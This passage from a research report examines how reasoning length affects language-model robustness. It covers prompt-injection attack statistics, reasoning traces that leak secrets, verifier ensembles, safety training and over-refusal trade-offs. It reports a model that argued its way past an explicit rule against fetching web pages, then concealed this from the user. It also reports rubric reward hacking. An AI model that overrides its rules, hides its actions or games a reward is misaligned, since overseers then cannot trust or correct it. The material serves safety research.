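About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which more careful reading or a search could often fix. Almost a quarter concerned predictions that experiments could eventually test. Only about a fifth were clearly about how to weigh different goals. A question with low agreement may therefore still be mostly checkable.

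Discussion alone didn't produce agreement, though. Across all judgements, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% after. It rose only among judgements the researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. So the discussions may have been most useful for showing which judgements to trust.

A model also may not recognise a better answer even when one exists. But the argument weakens any claim that reasoning must be useless wherever experts disagree.

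Reasoning could also improve a model's justification without settling the verdict. In the hospital example, a model could give a good answer by correcting the false claim about survival, explaining what follows from counting years of life, and stating that the choice depends on how the hospital weighs the two goals. A doctor could use that answer without accepting the model's recommendation. The answer would also be harder to manipulate in one respect, because anyone could see whether a new verdict followed from a new fact or only from a more insistent user.

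Models don't reliably reason this way. The one-sided arguments that Feng and colleagues found would make a justification worse as it got longer. The reasons a model states may also differ from the ones it used. Madur compared the framework each model named with the moral vocabulary in its visible reasoning. The two matched at least 90% of the time for three models, but only 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, though only 25 of Claude's reasoning texts contained enough of the relevant words to compare.

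Researchers could test justifications more directly by asking people who disagree about the verdict to count factual errors, contradictions and missing objections in answers written at different levels of reasoning effort. They would have to hide the effort level from these raters and control for length, because a longer answer can look more thorough without being better.

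## When more reasoning leaves a model less robust

With one Claude model, reasoning made prompt injection attacks in a web browser succeed nearly twice as often. Agents that browse the web or edit files have a simple rule for resisting these attacks, which is to take instructions from the user and treat anything else they read as information. Failure is also easy to measure, because a program can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file without being asked. The result suggests that a clear rule is not enough for reasoning to help agents resist attacks.

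### Agents with reasoning on and off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July, compares several models with reasoning on and off. Two of its tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each scenario. One test had 40 coding scenarios, and the other had 14 in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The third test used attacks by professional testers in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The table gives the results without added safeguards.

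| Test | Model | Successful attempts, reasoning off → on | Scenarios with at least one success, off → on |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 17.44% → 7.03% | 38 → 23 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.41% → 0.56% | 8 → 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.29% → 0.31% | 6 → 7 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 6.21% → 7.14% | 9 → 7 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.39% → 0.54% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 6.04% → 2.25% | 7 → 4 of 14 |
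| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 17.8% → 31.5% | 60 → 81 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 4.30% → 3.70% | 15 → 11 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 1.01% → 0.93% | 7 → 9 of 129 |

Reasoning cut the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 by 60% but raised that of browser attacks by 77%. Both effects were spread over many scenarios, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

The results for Opus 5 are much less informative. On coding, about 45 out of 8,000 attacks succeeded with reasoning and 33 without. Chance could easily produce that difference, especially since attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In the computer-use test, all the successes came from a single scenario. When Anthropic added a safeguard, the order reversed, with 0.25% of attacks succeeding with reasoning and 0.43% without.

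So the evidence that a clear rule isn't enough comes mostly from Opus 4.8 in the browser. One possible explanation is that the rule is harder to apply there. In the arithmetic tests on o1, tags marked the exact passage to ignore. A web page has no such tags, and an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds there, such as a request to enter a delivery address before paying, so it has to work out which ones belong to the user's task. A model that reasons may wrongly conclude that an injected instruction is part of the task, whereas a model that acted at once would have continued with what the user asked for.

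A late version of Opus 5 reasoned itself into breaking a clear rule, with no attacker involved. Its instructions told it not to fetch web pages with shell commands, and to inform the user if its normal tools couldn't reach a page. In its reasoning, the model called the rule "unambiguous", then argued that applying it strictly would be absurd, and ended up "fairly confident" that the command was allowed. It fetched the page and didn't tell the user. Anthropic examined the episode with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output suggested some awareness that the action was deceptive. This is speculative, but if that reading is right, the model could tell that it was breaking the rule, and the extra reasoning supplied an excuse. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored.

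The browser result may also have occurred because the attacks suited one mode better than the other. People who develop attacks against models with reasoning on will tend to find ones that work in that mode, so switching reasoning off will look like a protection. The coding test has a related weakness, because Shade had tuned its attacks on earlier models before using them on the latest ones. An attacker tuned on Opus 5 would probably do better against it. A fair comparison would need one attacker tuned against each model with reasoning on and another tuned with it off.

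These figures also can't show how attack success changes as reasoning gets longer. A model with reasoning switched on may write a sentence or several pages, and the success rates combine all of these cases. Attack success could fall over the first few hundred tokens and then rise, and comparing reasoning on with reasoning off would miss this. Longer reasoning did help in the web-page test by Zaremba and colleagues, but nobody had adapted that attack to the model. Running the browser attacks at each effort level would show whether their result holds against more skilled attackers.

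### Larger differences than the reasoning setting

With reasoning on, browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 more than eight times as often as against Opus 5. Coding attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, a more capable model, only 0.45% of the time, but browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time. According to VentureBeat, the older Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but a single attack through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with reasoning on. The model's training and the kind of task therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether it reasons.

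A comparison with OpenAI's models supports the same conclusion. Anthropic also tested the models on 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models. The other two did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Every model had reasoning on, so the test doesn't show what reasoning contributed, but it does show that reasoning alone doesn't make models similarly robust. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's own report on the earlier GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services.

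Added safeguards also had a larger effect than reasoning. Anthropic's strongest set scans incoming material for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. With these safeguards, one browser attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, both with and without reasoning, and none succeeded against Opus 5. In the coding test, scanning alone reduced attack success against Opus 4.8 to 2.09% with reasoning and 4.11% without, and against Opus 5 to 0.18% either way. VentureBeat reported that in an earlier round of browser tests in May, attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and 0% without.

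As models improve, we will learn less from comparing them with reasoning on and off, because reasoning can't prevent many attacks if almost none succeed without it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent tests. Resisting a third party's hidden instructions and refusing a user's harmful requests are different skills, so a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

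### When an attacker can read the reasoning

So far, an attack has counted as successful only if it changed the model's answer or actions. Wu and colleagues also counted a failure if the model's reasoning contained a secret, harmful content or signs of an injected instruction, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made open models less robust, although the same models had held steady or improved when only the final answer counted.

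The reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B, an open model from DeepSeek, was free of injected content about 90% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with a budget of 16,000. The same model's resistance to leaking secrets fell by roughly 60%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20–40% across the models tested.

The reason is mostly arithmetic. If each token has a probability $p$ of giving something away, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is

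$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With a risk of one in 10,000 per token, the chance of a leak is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. If the risk varies but never drops below $p$, the formula gives the minimum chance of a leak. Even without that assumption, the chance can't fall as a given text gets longer, because later tokens can't undo an earlier leak.

Assuming a constant risk per token is too simple, though. R1-Qwen-14B's result at 100 tokens implies a risk of about one in 950 per token. At that rate, nearly every 16,000-token text would contain a leak. A final figure of 20% would instead imply an average risk of about one in 10,000. Some prompts are probably much riskier than others, and the riskiest ones produce leaks early. Anthropic's computer-use test shows how an average can mislead. If every attempt on Opus 5 had carried the same 0.54% risk, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about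 nine of the 14 scenarios, but they broke only one.

Reasoning can help a model follow a rule by restating it, but if the rule is about a secret, restating it may mean writing the secret down. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, the model reminded itself not to reveal the code "noragrets". Such a reminder can make the answer safer, but it exposes the code to anyone who can read the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. In most prompt-injection attacks, the attacker wants to change the final output, so the attack fails if the model considers the injected instruction and then rejects it. The steep fall for R1-Qwen-14B is therefore less alarming than it looks. But an attacker who wants a secret succeeds if it appears even once, including in the reasoning. Similarly, refusing a harmful request does little good if the reasoning has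 already worked out the dangerous details.

Hiding the reasoning removes much, but not all, of this risk. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to each reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Tool use during reasoning is a bigger problem. A model can correct a wrong sum before answering, but it can't take back an email, so self-verification works only if nothing irreversible happens before the check. To test this, Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside software while reasoning, then counted unsafe calls. Phi-4-Reasoning made none with a budget of 100 tokens, but its robustness fell to about 87% with a budget of 8,000. The models had no real tools and only wrote out the calls as text, so the experiment is a rough guide to how real agents behave. Still, for an agent that acts as it reasons, $L$ could stand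 for the number of actions, and a long task would give even a model that rarely makes mistakes many chances to make a serious one.

### Why the longest reasoning often fails

Even when only the final answer counts, unusually long reasoning can accompany lower robustness. Zaremba and colleagues compared cases with the same reasoning setting but different amounts of computation. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in those with a typical amount. The researchers suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

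This finding can be true even though the main result is that more reasoning makes models more robust. The main result compares settings that the researchers chose, while this one compares cases within a setting, where the model determined how long to reason. Hard cases may have caused both the longer reasoning and the failures.

The model of drafting and checking from earlier in the report predicts this pattern. Suppose an AI model stops at the first draft that passes its check, which accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Half the questions are easy, with 80% of drafts right, and half are hard, with 10% right. The AI model answers 97% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly, or 74% overall, compared with 45% if it submitted its first drafts unchecked. But answers that pass on the first draft are right 88% of the time, while those that take six or more drafts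 are right only 50% of the time. Almost all the questions that take that many drafts are hard ones, and without the check the AI model would get only 10% of hard questions right.

A real model may also get into loops that make its answers worse. Cutting its reasoning short would help if loops cause the errors, but would make the model less robust if it reasons for longer because the questions are hard.

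Researchers could generate many reasoning texts for the same attacked prompt and compare the long ones with the short ones, which would control for differences between prompts. But an early mistake could still cause both the extra length and the failure. A better test would be to stop some of the texts at random points and force an answer, so that the model's difficulties would not determine where the reasoning ended.

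Attackers can manipulate the reasoning itself, including how long it lasts. Zaremba and colleagues found o1-mini considerably more vulnerable than o1-preview to attacks meant to shorten its reasoning. Operators can watch for unusually short reasoning, but most of the other attacks the researchers tried did not shorten it much, and some lengthened it, so those attacks must have worked in some other way.

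### Second thoughts about right answers

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking the model. Before Opus 5 was released, Anthropic staff saw it repeatedly reconsider its answers, especially at higher effort levels, and recheck answers it had already verified. Early users outside the company said it sometimes overthought and did worse at higher effort. These reports were informal, and Anthropic says that not all of the feedback matched its own measurements.

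The result is more definite for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. But Fable 5 did best at maximum effort when judging research proposals, so the last increase in effort can help the same model on one task and not on another.

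Repeated revision may explain this. If each revision corrects a share $R$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $H$ of right ones, a model's accuracy $A_n$ after $n$ revisions follows

$$A_{n+1} = A_n(1-H) + (1-A_n)R$$

and moves towards $R/(R+H)$. With $R$ at 20% and $H$ at 4%, that level is 83%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains from reconsidering, while one that starts at 95% loses. In practice the rates will change from one revision to the next, but the example shows how the same habit of rechecking can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

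A fall in ordinary accuracy isn't necessarily a loss of robustness, but the two are connected if an attacker can influence the revisions. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and would normally rise towards 83% with revision. If a persuasive false argument raises $H$ from 4% to 20%, accuracy instead falls to 68% after one revision and 61% after two, and continues towards 50%. Extra reasoning that helps on ordinary questions would then make the attack more effective, unless the model can still tell its right answers from its wrong ones despite the false argument.

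## What can stand in for self-checking

When a model can't judge its own answer, a search engine, a program, another model, a written rule or a group of people may serve as a check instead. Some of these checks provide correctness, meaning that an answer fits the facts or applies a rule as intended. Some provide only consistency, meaning that similar cases get similar answers. Others provide legitimacy, meaning that the people affected have reason to accept the process behind a decision, even if they dislike the result.

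### Outside evidence and executable rules

A search tool can supply facts that the model can't recall, but it fails if the documents are wrong or hostile. A calculator or a test run gives a definite result, but that result won't answer the question if the model sets up the wrong calculation.

Programs can check safety rules too. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for household robots controlled by a language model. The guard has to look at the situation as well as the command, because turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a fork inside. Before each action, a second model examines the camera picture, the proposed action and the most similar past cases. It then writes a short Python test, such as one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife, and the guard blocks the action if the test finds a danger. Other tests cover the order of actions. For example, a test can require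 the robot to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on, and the guard adds that action to the plan if necessary.

The researchers compared several guards in simulated homes. The table gives averages for three robot agents built on GPT-4o.

| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| A model judges each action | 7.6% | 24.1% |
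| Fixed rules written by people | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

Asking a model for a verdict stopped most of the dangerous tasks, but also most of the harmless ones. The fixed rules had the opposite problem. RoboSafe did well on both, and it still let through only about 5% of dangerous tasks when attackers disguised their requests as role-play, which left the scene in front of the robot unchanged.

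Python runs the tests exactly, but a model still has to choose them and describe the picture. If the model overlooks the fork, the microwave test passes. The guard also saves a new test for later use if its code runs without an error, even though the test could still be wrong. The guard was much weaker on long tasks where the danger depended on the order of actions, and the share of safe plans rose only from 10% to 36.7%.

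### Combining weak verifiers

When no program can check an answer, combining several unreliable verifiers may work better than using one. Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses 33 language models to score 100 answers to each question. It turns the scores into votes for or against each answer, drops the least useful verifiers and gives more weight to those that seem more accurate.

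Weaver estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, so it needs very few questions with known answers. In a simplified version, suppose that verifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ and that the verifiers make mistakes independently. Let $m_{ij}$ be the share of answers on which two verifiers agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then

$$m_{ij}=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1), \qquad 2a_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

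as long as all the verifiers do better than chance. If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Now suppose that half of all answers are right and only verifier 1 accepts a particular one. The odds that this answer is right are $9 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{7}$, or almost even, while a simple majority vote would reject it.

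Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on answers from Llama 3.3 70B to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and a majority vote among its 100 answers was right 72.2%. Weaver reached 87.7%, close to a perfect verifier's 91.9%. When the model judged its own answers, it scored about 68%, no better than its first attempt. So outside verifiers can make up for poor self-checking, at least when nobody is trying to fool them.

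Weaver performed poorly on very hard competition problems, where few of the 100 answers were right. It can also go wrong if verifiers share mistakes. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 in the example often make the same errors and so agree on 80% of answers. The formula counts their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, so it puts their accuracy at 97% and 82%, and ranks verifier 1, which is actually the best, last at 75%.

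### Judges that make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

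Better weighting closed at most 11% of this shortfall, even when Kohli used the right answers to set the weights. Weaver probably gained more from weighting because its verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was little reason to trust one much more than another.

Better judges may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

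This is bad for robustness, because an argument that fools one judge may fool most of them. Looking for contradictions in the models' answers won't necessarily expose the problem either, because if models share an error and apply it consistently, their answers won't contradict each other (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

### Training a verifier with reference answers

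Mistakes in a solution are easier to find when you can compare it with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this fact to train verifiers. One copy of a model sees a problem, a flawed attempt and the reference solution, and writes a criticism. The researchers train another copy to produce similar criticism without seeing the reference. That copy can then check attempts at new problems without a reference solution.

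Qwen3-8B was tested on science questions it had failed on every earlier attempt. With no verifier, it now answered 1.5% of them correctly. When the untrained model acted as its own verifier, criticising and revising its work, accuracy rose to only 2.1%, but with the trained verifier it reached 21.0%. On somewhat easier questions, the untrained verifier made no difference, while the trained one raised accuracy from 11.5% to 42.4%.

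Part of the benefit came from the verifier's comments rather than its verdict. In a math test, the researchers always told the model truthfully whether its answer was right. Adding the untrained verifier's comments still raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. If every draft is wrong, accepting or rejecting drafts doesn't help, but pointing out the mistake can help the model write a better one.

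The untrained verifier also became more approving over successive rounds even though the answers weren't improving, so more rounds of checking would have made the system more confident but no more accurate. Training the verifier largely fixed this.

The method needs reference solutions during training, and Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether it would work for other kinds of task. For a value conflict, the reference solution would be somebody's opinion. A verifier trained on it could be very good at finding departures from that opinion, which would help make answers consistent but not correct.

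### Teaching a model its rules

For safety decisions, the reference can be a written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach a model the text of its rules. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had no safety training, gave it requests along with the relevant rules, and collected responses whose reasoning referred to the rules. A second model that could see the rules filtered these responses. OpenAI then removed the rules from the requests and trained the first model on the result, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI used scores from the second model to reward the first for using the rules well.

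In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to pay for something without the police finding out. o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI used the method on its o-series, the family that Zaremba and colleagues attacked, so longer reasoning may have helped those models partly by giving them more chances to recall rules they had already learned.

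A written policy doesn't remove the need for a good judge. When Zhang and colleagues had models apply OpenAI's specification to 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of them and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. A model trained on Claude's verdicts would learn a different policy than one trained on o3's, even though both judges applied the same text.

More recent methods also reward the safety reasoning itself. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that complicated attacks require more safety reasoning. Their training gives a model 1 point if its safety reasoning suits the complexity of the request, 0 if there is too little or too much, and −1 if there is none. The model gains another point for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and loses a point for doing the opposite. The original version of the model acts as the judge.

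On the WildJailbreak set of jailbreaks, RAPO cut the attack success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.3% to 7.4%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 99.2% to 90.4%. The training included attacks from the same research project as WildJailbreak, so some of the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. On another set of attacks, the success rate fell from 16.6% to 2.7%.

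### Do these methods only increase refusals?

Ri and colleagues tested RAPO and several similar methods on their own set of harder prompts, and concluded that safety training mostly trades one kind of error for another. RAPO increased over-refusal in all four models they tested. But I used their results to calculate the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and the picture is more mixed by that measure.

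| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after RAPO | Harmless prompts refused, before and after RAPO | Difference between the two rates, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 65.3% | 6.0% → 35.0% | 7.1 → 30.3 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 82.3% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 8.2 → 32.4 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 44.6% | 38.5% → 53.4% | 14.2 → −8.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% → 56.0% | 44.9% → 67.5% | 28.6 → −11.5 points |

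Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think became much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they still refused a third or half of harmless requests, which is too many for a good product. The other two models ended up refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Wei and colleagues tested RAPO only on Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, so the method may not work on models with different earlier training.

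A method newer than Ri and colleagues' study suggests that over-refusal depends partly on what training rewards. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to score separately whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are both free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer is useful. GPT-4o scores each response using guidance that another model writes for each prompt.

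After training without any harmless requests, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave safe responses to 99.0% of harmful prompts, up from 51.7%, but its false refusals rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers added harmless requests and rewarded the model for recognising them, false refusals fell to 22.3%, still nearly five times the rate before training, while safe responses fell only slightly, to 96.1%. The objection is therefore right that this kind of training tends to increase false refusals, but adding harmless requests can reduce the increase.

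Sun and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable", but one language model assigns the rewards and another writes the guidance. A reward therefore shows that a response meets a model's interpretation of safety. Meeting that interpretation may be close to being correct for clear violations, but for borderline requests it shows only that the response is consistent with the model's view.

### Precise rules can be the wrong rules

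A hospital could replace "a reasonable chance of recovery" with "at least a 20% chance of recovery". A model could then check its decisions easily, and an attacker would find it harder to argue about what "reasonable" means. But the new rule excludes a patient with a 19% chance, even one who would benefit most from the treatment. It also gives an attacker an exact number to aim for, since raising one estimate from 19% to 20% changes the outcome.

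The same thing happens with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers used a rubric to train models for medical consultations. The models covered five percentage points more of the rubric's criteria, but the appropriateness of their answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. When two other models compared the answers without seeing the rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

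A better grader doesn't fix a flawed rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even when strong models applied a rubric accurately, training could raise the rubric score while making answers worse overall. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

One remedy is to drop some of the rubric's criteria at random during each training step, so that the model doesn't always train against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts. Both methods may make a rubric harder to exploit, but someone still has to decide what a good answer is.

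The self-verification view is incomplete as practical advice. Making a task easier to check should help a model reason its way to the specified answer, but it can also move that answer further from what people wanted. Precise rules, such as never sending a password to a stranger, are best suited to cases where a mistake is serious and the boundary is easy to state.

### Debate

Some methods try to make a contested question easier to judge without first writing a precise rule for answering it. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. The judge may find it easier to recognise a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out. If one model falsely says that a drug is more likely to save the younger patient, the other can direct the judge to the survival figures.

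Debate works only if true objections are sufficiently more persuasive than false ones. Suppose that half of all proposed answers are right, and that a judge working alone accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. About 64% of the answers it accepts are then right. If an opponent's criticism lowers the acceptance of wrong answers to 18%, that share rises to 83%. But if false objections also lower the acceptance of right answers to 30%, the share falls to about 63%, slightly below what the judge achieved alone.

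This is a worry when the judge is a model, since *Challenging the Evaluator* found that longer arguments can sway models even when the reasoning is wrong. Human discussion isn't reliable either, judging by the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study, though their short discussions were not structured debates.

Debate can help a judge reach the right answer on the factual parts of a dispute. It can also show the judge the best case for each side on questions of values, but the verdict on those will still depend on the judge's own priorities. That verdict gains legitimacy only if the people affected accept the judge.

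### Panels and public input

People with different views may make better judges than several similar models. Kohli estimated that human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of language questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This probably overstates the humans' independence, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one that most of 100 annotators chose, which means that most annotators can't share a mistake. The definition also counts a model as wrong if it gives the answer that 45 annotators chose instead of the one that 55 chose, even though the sentence may be ambiguous.

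When values conflict, a panel can show what a group of people would decide, but a small panel does this unreliably. If 60% of the public would give a scarce drug to the younger of two patients, about 27% of randomly chosen nine-person panels would have a majority for the older one. With 101-person panels, that falls to about 2%. Even a large panel only measures the majority view, which may not be the right answer.

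A panel for every request would be slow and expensive. The public could instead help decide in advance which values should count and choose rules that reflect them. The model would then apply those rules and could check whether it had followed them. An attacker who argues that the young deserve priority would have to get the model to break a rule, rather than win an open moral argument.

Public input may still not produce a clear rule. Suppose a third of people rank saving the most years of life first, saving the most lives second and holding a lottery third. Another third rank lives first, then the lottery, then years. The rest rank the lottery first, then years, then lives. Two thirds of people then prefer years to lives, two thirds prefer lives to the lottery, and two thirds prefer the lottery to years, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which rule wins.

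People may also agree on a principle only because it is vague. The rule that replies should show a desire to benefit humanity sounds uncontroversial, but He and colleagues' models rarely all agreed on whether a reply followed it. The public would have to consider specific cases as well as general principles, and be able to change rules that turn out badly. Even then, a minority may have good reason to reject a rule, especially one that harms them.

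### Several answers, or none

If no public rule settles a question, a model can present more than one defensible answer. In the hospital example, it could give the argument for each patient and the principle behind it, then leave the choice to the hospital.

Having the model list defensible positions would make it harder to push into a single verdict, but an attacker could try to get a false claim onto the list by presenting it as one side of a debate. The model needs a standard for what belongs there, and a claim that contradicts good evidence isn't defensible just because some people believe it. The method also doesn't suit an agent that has to act, such as one deciding which of two patients gets a hospital's only course of treatment.

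In such a case, the model can abstain or pass the decision to a person, but it has to recognise which cases to pass on. Disagreement between judges is one possible signal, and Kohli's results allow a rough estimate of how well it works. In the main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right about 63% of the time.

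If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, letting the system decide alone is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% accurate. The system should therefore decide the cases on which all nine models agree and refer the rest to people. People would still handle about two thirds of the cases, and nobody would review the 29 cases on which all nine models agreed on the wrong answer.

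Passing difficult cases to another model would be cheaper, but may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both kinds made many of the same errors. Having one kind handle the other's uncertain cases brought only small gains. A referral is useful if the next judge has information the first lacks, or has the authority to make the choice.

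*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models to decide when to intervene in a situation and when to abstain. Before the reasoning started, a probe could identify about half the time which of five types of situation the model faced. Unlike the refusals that Ri and colleagues could predict from the first token, the decision itself appeared only late in the reasoning. Training may therefore be able to produce models that use their reasoning to decide, but this result doesn't show that the decisions were good.

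Referring too many decisions to people creates the same problem as refusing too many requests. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them carefully, and an attacker can hide a dangerous action among the rest. Referral works best when decisions are rare, serious or hard to reverse, and when the reviewer has enough time and evidence to disagree with the model.

### Choosing a substitute

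Most real tasks need a combination of substitutes for self-checking. A hospital could use search to check survival rates, a program to calculate the benefits, a public process to choose the priorities, and a doctor to make the final decision.

| Task | Suitable substitutes | What they provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Calculators and proof checkers; combined or trained verifiers where no formal proof is available | Correctness | The calculation or formal statement may not match the question, and verifiers may share errors |
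| Code | Tests, executable safety rules and human review of risky changes | Correctness in the cases that the checks cover | The checks may miss unusual inputs or a deliberate backdoor |
| Facts | Search across independent sources; abstention when evidence is missing | Correctness if the sources are reliable | Sources may be false, hostile or copied from one another |
| Ambiguous policies | Clarification from the policy's authors, training on the written rules and referral of borderline cases | Consistency, and legitimacy if the authors have the authority to decide | A clearer rule may be the wrong one |
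| Value conflicts | Public input into rules, panels with differing views, several defensible answers and referral to an accountable person; debate for the factual premises | Legitimacy, and correctness on the factual premises | The result depends on who takes part and how they decide, and a minority may reasonably object |
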